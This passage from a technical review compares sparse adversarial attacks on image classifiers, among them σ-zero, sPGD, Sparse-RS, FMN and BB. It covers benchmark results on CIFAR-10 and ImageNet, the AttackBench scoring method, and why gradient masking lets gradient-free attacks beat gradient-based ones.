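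The test doesn't measure what the smooth count, one of the paper's two main innovations, contributes, because every row includes it. A second experiment shows that the smooth count's exact shape matters little. Cinà and colleagues varied σ from 0.0000001 to 0.1 and the starting threshold from 0 to 0.5. The median stayed between 12 and 14 features on C10 and between 5 and 7 on I1, an ordinary ImageNet model. The slope of 2σ/δ³ suggests that this is because σ multiplies every feature's slope equally, so normalising the gradient cancels it. The approximation is less accurate when σ is as large as 0.1, and the success rate on C10 with 50 features was lower there.

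### FMN, VFGA and BBadv

Three other minimum-norm attacks came closest to σ-zero, and each searches in a different way.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, short for fast minimum-norm. FMN sets a budget for the number of changes and adjusts it during the run. Each iteration takes a step that lowers the margin, then keeps only as many of the largest changes as the budget allows. The budget shrinks by a small percentage if the image is misclassified and grows if it is not. The increase is estimated from the gradient until the first success and is a small percentage after that. FMN limits the number of changes, whereas σ-zero sets a minimum size for each change and lets the number vary. FMN also works under the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, and its only special adaptation to sparse perturbations is how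 it cuts the perturbation down to the budget.

VFGA, the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack from *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020), changes one feature at a time. It uses the gradient to pick the most promising feature to raise and the most promising one to lower, draws ten random sizes for each change, runs the model on all 20 candidates and keeps the best. It never revisits a feature, so an early mistake stays in the perturbation. It stops at the first misclassification, which keeps the number of passes low, but it holds many candidates in memory at once. On every ImageNet model in the σ-zero paper, it exceeded the graphics card's 40 GB of memory, and Cinà and colleagues had to rerun it in smaller batches.

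The Brendel & Bethge attack, or BB, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), works in the opposite direction. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which may look nothing like the original. It moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes, and then follows the boundary to the closest point it can find. Each step solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original while staying on a flat approximation of the boundary, within the valid colours and within a limited distance. A variant, BBadv, starts from a real image of another class, which avoids the frequent failures of BB's default starting point.

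### Results at 1,000 steps

Cinà and colleagues ran these attacks for up to 1,000 iterations on two MNIST models, ten CIFAR-10 models and six ImageNet models. They used the full test sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 images for ImageNet, and kept σ-zero's settings the same throughout. The table shows the median number of changed features and, in brackets, the mean seconds per image.

| Model | FMN | VFGA | BBadv | σ-zero |
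|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 (MNIST, robust) | 24 (0.22) | 57 (0.05) | 89 (0.71) | 9 (0.31) |
| C5 (CIFAR-10, ordinary) | 7 (0.60) | 11 (0.17) | 7 (4.57) | 5 (0.74) |
| C1 (CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained) | 26 (0.59) | 24 (0.59) | 16 (4.68) | 11 (0.73) |
| C3 (CIFAR-10, l1-trained) | 52 (0.24) | 51 (0.32) | 34 (5.28) | 32 (0.43) |
| I1 (ImageNet, ordinary) | 12 (0.73) | 14 (1.22) | 7 (231.67) | 5 (1.18) |
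| I4 (ImageNet, l-infinity-trained) | 58 (4.28) | 66 (33.88) | 31 (178.06) | 23 (5.72) |

σ-zero had the lowest median on all ten CIFAR-10 models. Its lead over FMN was large, at little extra cost in time. Its lead over BBadv was often small. On C3, for example, the two succeeded on 73.02% and 72.43% of images with 50 features. But on I1 BBadv took almost 200 times as long. Both attacks made about 2,000 passes through the model, so nearly all of the difference comes from the work between passes. Brendel and colleagues had expected their optimisation step to add little to the running time, which evidently did not hold for this implementation on large images. Attacks that minimise the l1 norm or another substitute for the l0 norm did much worse. On C1, the median was 63 features for PDPGD, 90 for EAD and all 3,072 for SparseFool.

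With only 100 iterations, σ-zero still fooled every model on every image when it could change any number of features, but its perturbations were larger. Their median size rose from 11 to 16 on C1 and from 5 to 10 on I1. BBadv had the smaller median on five of the ten CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero on four, and they tied on one. σ-zero's advantage in perturbation size therefore depends on running enough iterations, although it was still far faster than BBadv.

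The medians include images that the model misclassified without any attack, which count as zero changes. I1 classifies about 76.5% of images correctly, so the median for those images must be at least the published five. On two other ImageNet models, I5 and I6, every attack had a median of zero. This would mean that the models misclassified at least half of the unaltered images, yet the paper lists their clean accuracy as 55.6% and 64.0%. The gap for I6 is too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000 images, so the medians for these two models are unreliable.

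Results on ordinary models also add to the doubts about SAIF's reported success with a single feature on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16. Césaire and colleagues ran BB on VGG-19, a closely related model, and needed a median of six features.

*AttackBench*, a later comparison in which Cinà and colleagues limited each attack to 2,000 passes, also favors σ-zero. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found, and it scores each attack by how closely its results match this combined best. σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet, and the runner-up on CIFAR-10, FMN, scored 85.3%. A score near 100% means that the other attacks rarely found a smaller perturbation, but one may still exist. The l0 ranking also covered only five different attacks and did not include BBadv, the closest rival in the earlier tests.

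### One run for every budget

A minimum-norm attack returns a number for each image, the size of the smallest perturbation it found. The success rate at any budget k is then the share of images whose number is at most k:

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[\|\delta^*_x\|_0 \le k\big]$$

Suppose the smallest perturbations found for five images change 0, 4, 11, 19 and 60 features. The success rate is then 40% at k = 10, 80% at k = 24 and 100% at k = 60, and the rest of the curve can be drawn without further computation. Pintor and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation.

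A fixed-budget attack needs many runs to give the same information. Césaire and colleagues had to try one budget after another for several hours to find the smallest at which Sparse-RS succeeded on every image, which was ten pixels on a ResNet-18. Because Sparse-RS always uses its whole budget, it changed a median of 30 features at that setting, compared with 11 for VFGA.

*AttackBench* automates such a search for each image. It starts with a budget of 100 features, halves it after a success or doubles it after a failure, and then narrows the range by repeated bisection. The ten runs share 2,000 passes, so each gets only about 200, while a minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 in one run. This puts PGD0, the only fixed-budget attack in the l0 ranking, at a disadvantage.

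The full curve can also expose a broken attack. With no limit on the number of features, an attacker could replace the whole image, so the success rate should reach 100%. BB with its default starting point reached only 14.70% on C1, where 10.31% of images were already misclassified before the attack. At 24 features, BB reached 13.27% and σ-zero reached 76.53%, so BB's result alone could make the model look very robust when it was not.

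One run covers every budget only if the budget is counted in the unit that the attack minimises. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran σ-zero once per image, without a budget, and counted an image as broken at k if the result differed from the original in at most k pixels. But σ-zero keeps the perturbation that changes the fewest features. If it finds one that changes 12 features in 12 pixels and another that changes 15 features in 5 pixels, it keeps the first and discards the second, which would have succeeded at k = 5. A pixel curve from such a run is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be looser than the bound the same search could have provided.

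## Which attack is strongest?

σ-zero and sPGD each beat the other by a wide margin in at least one published comparison. Three sets of experiments supply most of the evidence on how the attacks rank. None of them includes all five, and they differ in several settings that could affect the result.

| | Zhong and Liu | Cinà and colleagues | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
|---|---|---|---|
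| Unit of the budget | pixels | features | pixels |
| Main budgets on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 24, 50 and 100 | 20 |
| Steps | up to 10,000 | 1,000 (2,000 for Sparse-RS) | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 10,000 (1,000 for CornerSearch) | 10,000 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Attacks tested, out of the five | CornerSearch, Sparse-RS, SAIF, sPGD | Sparse-RS, sPGD, σ-zero | Sparse-RS, sPGD, σ-zero |

Zhong and Liu developed sPGD, and Cinà and colleagues developed σ-zero. In each paper, the new attack beat the other white-box attacks in all or nearly all comparisons. The 2026 comparison was published with a different attack, GRS, so it is less likely to favour sPGD or σ-zero.

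### Sparse-RS against sPGD

Zhong and Liu attacked ten CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained with l-infinity, l2 or l1 perturbations. The table shows robust accuracy for one model of each type when attacks can change up to 20 pixels. Each model is named after its training method.

| Model | No attack | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | SAIF | sPGD (sparse) | sPGD (unprojected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
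| DKL (l-infinity) | 92.2% | 33.1% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 9.9% | 15.8% |
| PORT (l2) | 89.8% | 30.4% | 10.5% | 48.0% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| l1-APGD (l1) | 80.7% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 18.8% |

The other seven models follow the same pattern. Sparse-RS was the strongest of these attacks on all four l-infinity models, by 0.6 to 3.2 points over the better version of sPGD. sPGD was the strongest on all four l2 models, by 2.9 to 4.7 points, and on both l1 models, by about seven points. Taking the better of two versions gives sPGD two attempts, but using only the sparse version would not change which attack was strongest on any model.

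SAIF was the weakest of the five attacks in the table on all ten models, and CornerSearch was the second weakest. CornerSearch did better with smaller budgets. With 10 pixels on the l1-APGD model, it left 51.4% of images correctly classified, compared with 51.1% for Sparse-RS. SAIF did better on larger images. Zhong and Liu also tested an ordinary model for German traffic signs, with images scaled to 224 by 224 and a budget of 600 pixels. SAIF cut robust accuracy to 9.5% and Sparse-RS cut it to 18.0%, but both versions of sPGD cut it to 0.3%.

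The budget also affects how Sparse-RS compares with sPGD. On the four l-infinity models, Sparse-RS led by 3.5 to 7.6 points with 10 pixels, a larger lead than with 20. Zhong and Liu suggest that a small budget leaves fewer combinations to search, which helps an attack that proposes changes at random. ImageNet results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fit this explanation. Sparse-RS beat the better version of sPGD on four of five models with 20 pixels, on two with 50 and on none with 100. But on one l2-trained CIFAR-10 model, sPGD was ahead at every budget tested from 5 to 30 pixels.

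Zhong and Liu tested only convolutional networks, so their finding that Sparse-RS wins on l-infinity models may not apply to other designs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* confirmed it on four convolutional networks but found the opposite on XCiT, a transformer also trained against l-infinity perturbations. With 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, XCiT's robust accuracy was 9.7% under the better version of sPGD and 16.3% under Sparse-RS. For an ImageNet version of XCiT with 50 pixels, the figures were 30.5% and 40.3%. Two XCiT models are weak evidence about transformers in general, but they show that the type of adversarial training doesn't determine which attack will win.

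### σ-zero in features

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks by stopping it as soon as it found a misclassification within the budget. They measured the budget in features and gave the white-box attacks 1,000 steps each. Sparse-RS got 2,000 queries because it makes no backward passes. The table shows success rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Features | Sparse-RS | sPGD (sparse) | sPGD (unprojected) | σ-zero |
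|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (CIFAR-10, l-infinity) | 24 | 72.5% | 66.4% | 66.3% | 77.1% |
| C2 (CIFAR-10, l2) | 24 | 59.2% | 58.9% | 64.8% | 75.1% |
| C3 (CIFAR-10, l1) | 24 | 30.9% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| C4 (CIFAR-10, l1) | 24 | 49.4% | 50.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| C4 (CIFAR-10, l1) | 50 | 63.0% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| I1 (ImageNet, ordinary) | 100 | 89.3% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| I4 (ImageNet, l-infinity) | 100 | 45.9% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 78.8% |

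The paper reports that σ-zero outperformed the other attacks in 17 of 18 configurations, all except C4. This appears to count models rather than separate results, since there were 18 models. At 24 features, another attack also beat σ-zero on one MNIST model and on three more CIFAR-10 models (C5, C6 and C7), so σ-zero had the highest success rate on six of the ten CIFAR-10 models. It trailed by less than one percentage point in every exception. At 50 features, it led on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 models, tied on one and lost on C4.

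Its lead was clearest on ImageNet, where at 100 features it beat the best competing attack on all six models, by 4.3 to 12.5 points. Sparse-RS was far behind on I4, the XCiT model on which it had also done very badly in the pixel test.

### σ-zero in pixels

In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero was one of the weaker attacks on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 20 pixels, it left 18.8% to 37.1% of images correctly classified on nine adversarially trained models, while the better version of sPGD left 5.8% to 15.4%. σ-zero and PGD0 each left between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as sparse-AutoAttack did. PGD0 beat σ-zero on six of the nine models, although its success rate in the feature test on C1 was only 38.2%, about half of σ-zero's. On an ordinary model with a budget of five pixels, Sparse-RS left 6.8% of images correctly classified, sPGD left 8.7%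 and σ-zero left 26.7%.

σ-zero did much better on ImageNet. The next table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images with a budget of 50 pixels. Salman and Wong led the research that introduced the models in the table.

| Model | sPGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | σ-zero | PGD0 | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
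| Salman ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

σ-zero was stronger than Sparse-RS and both versions of sPGD on the Salman and Wong ResNet-50 models. On the Wong model it even left fewer images unbroken than the whole ensemble, but the difference is only seven images out of 1,000. Its two-image deficit to sPGD on the Salman ResNet-18 is just as inconclusive. On XCiT, however, it trailed sPGD by 67 images.

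The scores for PGD0 and GreedyPixel probably understate what those attacks can do. PGD0 used the same step size as on CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many features, so each step changes them by an average of 0.003 instead of 0.15. The ordinary ResNet-50's 48.2% robust accuracy against PGD0 is also hard to reconcile with the attack's much stronger results in the 2022 Sparse-RS experiments. GreedyPixel could compute its pixel order from the target model's own gradients, but to stay within the budget it could try only the first 50 pixels in that order and could not replace any that turned out to be useless.

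### Why σ-zero and sPGD swap places

The unit of the budget seems to be the main reason. The next table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity perturbations. The models are similar but not identical across rows.

| Test | Robust accuracy under σ-zero | Robust accuracy under the better version of sPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 24 features, 1,000 steps, four models | 18.8%–26.0% | 26.5%–36.5% |
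| 20 pixels, 10,000 steps, five models | 18.8%–28.3% | 8.7%–10.0% |

A budget of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed features, so an attack that uses all three channels of each pixel should do much better than it does with a budget of 24 features. sPGD did much better, but σ-zero's results hardly changed.

The ImageNet XCiT model appears in both papers and allows a more direct check. In the minimum-norm test by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero left 34.9% of images unbroken at 50 features. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it left 37.2% unbroken at 50 pixels, despite running for ten times as many steps. The two tests used different images, and a gap this small could easily be chance. Still, the results suggest that σ-zero does not often change several channels of the same pixel. If it did, many of its perturbations with more than 50 features would have fitted within 50 pixels,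 and the second figure would have been clearly lower.

σ-zero's objective explains why it gains so little. Its smooth count charges for each channel separately, so changing a second channel of an already changed pixel costs as much as changing a new pixel. Under a pixel budget, the second and third channels are free. sPGD takes advantage of this because its mask switches on whole pixels, while σ-zero behaves almost as if the budget were 50 features. That makes its ImageNet results more impressive. It matched or beat sPGD on three of the four adversarially trained models, to within two images, while making little use of the extra channels.

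The number of steps cannot explain the reversal between σ-zero and sPGD, at least up to 5,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues repeated most of their tests with five times as many steps. The table shows σ-zero's lead over sPGD, in percentage points at 24 features, on the four retested CIFAR-10 models where that lead had been largest.

| Model | Lead over sPGD, 1,000 steps | Lead over sPGD, 5,000 steps | Lead over Sparse-RS, 2,000 queries | Lead over Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries |
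|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 4.6 | −2.0 |
| C2 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| C9 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| C10 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1.1 |

The lead over sPGD barely changed, but the lead over Sparse-RS shrank on every model and disappeared on C1. Cinà and colleagues say Sparse-RS needs at least 2,000 queries to converge, but these results show that it was still improving at that point. Their main comparison therefore understates Sparse-RS's strength more than sPGD's.

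The difference in goals has little effect when the budget counts features. σ-zero keeps the smallest perturbation it has found, so continuing after a success cannot turn it into a failure. On the six models for which the paper reports separate runs, the success rates for stopping at 24 features and for searching for the minimum differed by at most 0.6 points. The goal matters more when the budget counts pixels, because σ-zero can discard a perturbation that would have met the budget. Nobody recorded how often this happened in the 2026 test.

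Tuning is harder to assess. Counting features requires sPGD to score each channel separately, which triples the number of scores. If Cinà and colleagues kept the default β, each score moved about 42% less per step than in the pixel version. Zhong and Liu found that halving β raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points on one model, so the smaller steps alone are unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Cinà and colleagues also ran Sparse-RS with its default settings, whereas Zhong and Liu tuned it for robust models and the 2026 comparison used Zhong and Liu's settings.

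These experiments cannot show which attack would be stronger if both were designed for the same unit. Comparing them fairly in pixels would require a version of σ-zero that counts a pixel once however many of its channels change, applies its threshold to whole pixels and keeps the perturbation with the fewest pixels. For a fair comparison in features, sPGD would have to be tuned for separate channels. In either case, both attacks should run on the same models with the same number of steps. Until then, σ-zero's poor CIFAR-10 results in pixels are evidence against using the current version for pixel budgets, but they are only weak evidence that its search method is worse.

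### AttackBench

*AttackBench*, which ranked σ-zero first among its l0 attacks, tries to avoid disputes of this kind by running every attack on the same models with the same limit on passes. Its score covers the whole curve of robust accuracy instead of a single budget. Let ρ_a(k) be robust accuracy under attack a at budget k, and let ρ be accuracy without an attack. K is the smallest budget at which a combined attack, made up of the best perturbation that any attack found for each image, breaks every image. The local optimality of attack a on one model is

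$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho K - A_a}{\rho K - A_*}, \qquad A_a = \int_0^K \rho_a(k)\,dk$$

where A_* is the same area for the combined attack. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best known perturbation and 0% if it never succeeds within K. Global optimality is the average over all the models.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the best known perturbations change 5, 10, 15 and 50 features. K is then 50, and the area under the combined curve equals the average size, 20. Another attack needs 5, 14, 21 and 60 features. The 60 counts as 50 because the curve ends at K, so the area is 22.5 and the score is (50 − 22.5) / (50 − 20) = 27.5 / 30, or 91.7%.

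The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the best perturbation for the fourth image changed 200 features instead of 50, and the other attack still failed to match it, the score would rise to 98.2% with no change on the first three images. A score close to 100% can therefore hide differences at the small budgets that evaluators usually care about.

VFGA (80.2%), PGD0 (66.7%) and PDPGD (39.3%) ranked behind σ-zero and FMN on CIFAR-10. PGD0 dropped to last place on ImageNet, with 39.2%. σ-zero was also the most consistent. Its scores on the five CIFAR-10 models ranged from 96.7% to 99.8%, while PGD0's ranged from 42.6% to 91.0%.

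σ-zero is the only one of the five main attacks in this ranking. Cinà and colleagues left gradient-free attacks to future work, which excludes CornerSearch and Sparse-RS, and they did not test SAIF or sPGD. The benchmark also counts features, and three of its authors helped to develop σ-zero. It is good evidence that σ-zero beats older gradient attacks at finding small perturbations in features, but it has no bearing on the conflict with sPGD.

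### The leader in each setting

The table below covers models that were not trained against sparse attacks. It ranks only the five main attacks, using the better version of sPGD. Neither CornerSearch nor SAIF leads in any of these settings. The pixel results come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* and from Zhong and Liu, and the feature results come from Cinà and colleagues.

| Setting | Leading attack | Size of the lead and exceptions |
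|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels, ordinary model | Sparse-RS | 1.9 points over sPGD |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels, l-infinity-trained convolutional networks | Sparse-RS | 0.6 to 3.2 points over sPGD |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels, l-infinity-trained transformer | sPGD | 6.6 points over Sparse-RS, on one model |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels, l2-trained models | sPGD | 2.8 to 5.1 points over Sparse-RS |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels, l1-trained models | sPGD | 6.5 to 7.1 points over Sparse-RS; σ-zero not tested |
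| CIFAR-10, 24 features, 1,000 steps | σ-zero on six of ten models | Less than one point behind on the other four |
| CIFAR-10, 24 features, 5,000 steps | σ-zero on four of eight models | Sparse-RS 2.0 points ahead on C1; the other three nearly tied |
| ImageNet, 20 pixels | Sparse-RS on four of five models | sPGD ahead on the transformer; σ-zero not tested |
| ImageNet, 50 pixels | sPGD on three models, σ-zero on two | sPGD's lead is only two images on one of its three |
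| ImageNet, 100 pixels | sPGD on all five models | σ-zero not tested |
| ImageNet, 100 features | σ-zero on all six models | 4.3 to 12.5 points over the next best attack |

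## Why can an attack without gradients beat one that has them?

The widest gaps between black-box and white-box attacks appear on models trained to resist sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu trained four such CIFAR-10 models. They trained two on PGD0 attacks, one with standard adversarial training (PGD0-A) and one with a variant called TRADES (PGD0-T). They trained the other two, sAT and sTRADES, on sPGD attacks with the same two methods. The table shows the models' robust accuracy with a budget of 20 pixels.

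| Attack | Access | PGD0-A | PGD0-T | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 77.5% | 90.0% | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | white-box | 62.8% | 85.1% | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| PGD0 | white-box | 56.0% | 61.1% | 78.0% | 86.1% |
| SAIF | white-box | 47.9% | 67.9% | 76.6% | 84.9% |
| sPGD (sparse) | white-box | 9.9% | 27.3% | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| sPGD (unprojected) | white-box | 21.6% | 37.9% | 75.3% | 81.7% |
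| CornerSearch | black-box | 16.5% | 24.1% | 52.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 2.9% | 4.9% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | both | 2.4% | 4.5% | 36.2% | 61.7% |

Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on all four models. On sAT and sTRADES, even CornerSearch, a weak attack on most other models, beat every white-box attack by more than ten points. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later found almost the same pattern. Sparse-RS left 35.2% accuracy on sAT and 61.4% on sTRADES, compared with 75.0% and 80.5% for the better version of sPGD and 78.4% and 85.8% for σ-zero.

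### Testing a model with its own training attack

Someone who tested PGD0-A only with PGD0 would report a robust accuracy of 56.0%, but the true figure is at most 2.4%. The same test would rank PGD0-A well above one of the l-infinity-trained models, which had a robust accuracy of only 25.2% under PGD0. Under sparse-AutoAttack, the l-infinity-trained model did slightly better than PGD0-A, with a robust accuracy of 5.3%.

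Adversarial training can let an attack without gradients beat one that has them, because it measures the loss only on the images that the training attack finds. A model can lower that loss by becoming robust or by changing in a way that leads the attack to weaker perturbations. Testing with the same attack cannot show which happened.

sAT and sTRADES had a much stronger teacher, the 20-iteration version of sPGD with a budget of 120 pixels. sAT lowered the model's cross-entropy on the attacked images. sTRADES lowered the TRADES loss:

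$$\text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalises the model when its class probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one, and β sets the balance between the two terms. This training produced real robustness, since 61.7% for sTRADES is far above the result for any model trained against other kinds of perturbation. It also made sPGD overestimate the robustness of both models, by about 20 points for sTRADES and 39 for sAT.

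Sparse-RS could not simply be used as the training attack. Zhong and Liu report that its performance drops sharply below about 100 iterations and that training with 20 iterations gave trivial robustness.

One warning sign of gradient masking is a robust accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* raised the budget on sAT from 5 pixels to 30, robust accuracy fell from 80.1% to 72.0% under the better version of sPGD and from 73.0% to 19.5% under Sparse-RS. Six times as many pixels should lower accuracy by far more than eight points, so the sPGD result alone suggests that the attack is failing.

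### Two explanations

Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking under a pixel budget to projection, because projecting back into the non-convex set of allowed perturbations often moves the attack far from the gradient direction.

Something about the models must matter as well as projection. The allowed set is the same for every CIFAR-10 model with the same budget, yet sPGD beats Sparse-RS on models trained against l2 perturbations and loses badly to it on sAT.

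The second explanation is that a full pixel change is too large for the gradient to predict. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* states this as a bound on the prediction error (its Lemma 1):

$$\big|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\big| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

Here v is the colour change the attack makes at a previously unchanged pixel i, and Δm is the resulting change in the margin. The vector g_i is the margin's gradient with respect to that pixel, so ⟨g_i, v⟩ is the first-order estimate of Δm. C is the number of colour channels, and λ_i limits how fast g_i can change as the pixel's colour changes.

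The proof tracks the gradient as the pixel changes from its old colour to its new one. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g_i by at most λ_i t‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. Integrating this difference over the whole path gives an error of at most λ_i‖v‖²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

Sparse attacks are difficult because the error bound grows with the square of the change to a channel, while the predicted effect grows only linearly. Moving a channel by 1 instead of 8/255, a common l-infinity limit, makes the predicted effect about 32 times larger but the error bound about 1,000 times larger, so the bound is about 32 times as loose relative to the prediction. The lemma's guarantee that a new pixel will lower the margin holds only if the predicted drop exceeds λ_iC/2.

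The paper does not estimate λ_i, so the lemma explains how predictions can fail but does not identify the models on which they will. The lemma also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is only piecewise true for ReLU networks. sAT and sTRADES use softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so kinks in the activation function are not the reason sPGD's gradient-based predictions fail there.

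### How well the gradient predicts

The same paper compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of changing and restoring pixels. It ran a search on each model, stopped it before step 1,000, and took 64 images that the search had not yet broken. For each image, it tried changing every unchanged pixel to the colour chosen using the gradient, and restoring every changed pixel.

The table shows three of the results. The first column of figures is the correlation between the predicted and true change in the margin when the search adds a pixel. The second is how often the recommended colour was the best of the eight corners, which would be 12.5% by chance. The third is the rank correlation between the predicted and true effect of removing a pixel.

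| Model | Adding a pixel | Best colour | Removing a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four l2-trained | 0.10 to 0.28 | 30–36% | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, four l-infinity-trained convolutional | 0.17 to 0.19 | 29–33% | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained transformer | 0.18 | 26% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 23% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 | 13% | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 | 11% | −0.14 |
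| ImageNet, five models | −0.21 to 0.04 | 15–23% | 0.43 to 0.65 |

The first three rows cover the nine models from RobustBench. Even the highest correlation for adding a pixel, 0.28, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the true effects. The gradient also overestimates how much changing a pixel lowers the margin. On one l-infinity-trained model, the most promising 0.1% of unchanged pixels were predicted to lower the margin by an average of 0.46 but lowered it by 0.07. On two robust ImageNet models, pixels predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

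On sAT and sTRADES the correlations are negative, so the pixels that the gradient ranks highest tend to be poorer choices. The colours it suggests are no better than random ones. GreedyPixel, when restricted to the gradient's 20 highest-ranked pixels, left robust accuracy at 73.5% on sAT and 83.3% on sTRADES, close to the white-box attacks' results.

The correlations measured for removing a pixel help explain why, in the earlier rankings, Sparse-RS won on most l-infinity-trained models and sPGD on the l2-trained ones. On CIFAR-10, sPGD won on all five models where the correlation was at least 0.36, including the transformer that was an exception to that pattern. Sparse-RS won on all seven where it was 0.25 or less. But this is one of several statistics measured on only 12 models, and the rule fails on ImageNet, where Sparse-RS beat sPGD at 50 pixels on two robust models with correlations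 of 0.64 or higher.

A gradient that is misleading for single pixels can still be useful for other changes. Zhong and Liu also attacked sTRADES with groups of pixels, using an extended version of Sparse-RS. When the attacks could change one row of the image, robust accuracy was 83.1% under Sparse-RS and 54.6% under the sparse version of sPGD. With one 5 by 5 patch, the figures were 56.4% and 26.7%. sPGD was now the stronger attack on the same model, probably because there are only 32 rows to choose from but 96 colour values to adjust in each. sPGD also used much smaller steps for groups, and the gradient predicts small changes better.

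### Why it helps to keep only real improvements

Bad predictions do less damage if the attack checks each change before keeping it, as Sparse-RS does and sPGD does not.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates the difference with a simple model. An image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attack changes 20 at a time. It succeeds once its support includes at least ten helpful pixels. Suppose the gradient reveals nothing about which pixels are helpful. If the attack accepts every step, the chance that any one support succeeds is at most

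$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 7 × 10⁷. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. It finds its first helpful pixel after about 20 steps and, once it has nine, needs about 45 more for the tenth. It never has to find all ten at once, because it never gives up one it has already found.

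The model assumes that all helpful pixels lower the margin by the same amount, that their effects add up, and that each new pixel gets its best colour. With random corner colours, the 300 steps could become about 2,400. The assumption that effects add up matters more, because without it a search that rejects every change that raises the margin can get stuck. This assumption seems reasonable here, since the effects of adding one pixel and removing another were almost exactly additive on both sAT and sTRADES.

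However, the example compares two extremes. On most models, sPGD's gradient carries information, and an attack that uses it can do far better than one success in 70 million, even if it accepts every step.

A more realistic test uses GRS, which uses the gradient to help draw its swaps but normally keeps only those that lower the margin. Making it accept every swap raised robust accuracy on sTRADES from 58.0% to 87.2%. The change weakened the attack by 11.5 to 29.2 points on five CIFAR-10 settings and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet models. Both versions had access to the same gradients, so the difference comes from the acceptance rule.

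sPGD might not gain as much from the same rule, because GRS proposes partly random swaps and relies on the rule to filter them. On one l-infinity-trained model, GRS without the rule left 26.1%, while the sparse version of sPGD, which also lacks it, left 9.4%.

On sTRADES, before step 1,000, the swaps GRS drew with the gradient's help improved the margin only 0.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps. Yet over a full run, the share of images left unbroken was 3.4 percentage points lower for GRS than for Sparse-RS. The gradient must help over many steps in a way that measurements of single changes miss, and the paper lists this as an open question.

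### Training on a smoother loss

Gradient masking also interferes with training, especially when researchers use a weaker attack to save time. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cut sPGD from 20 iterations per training step to one. Robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

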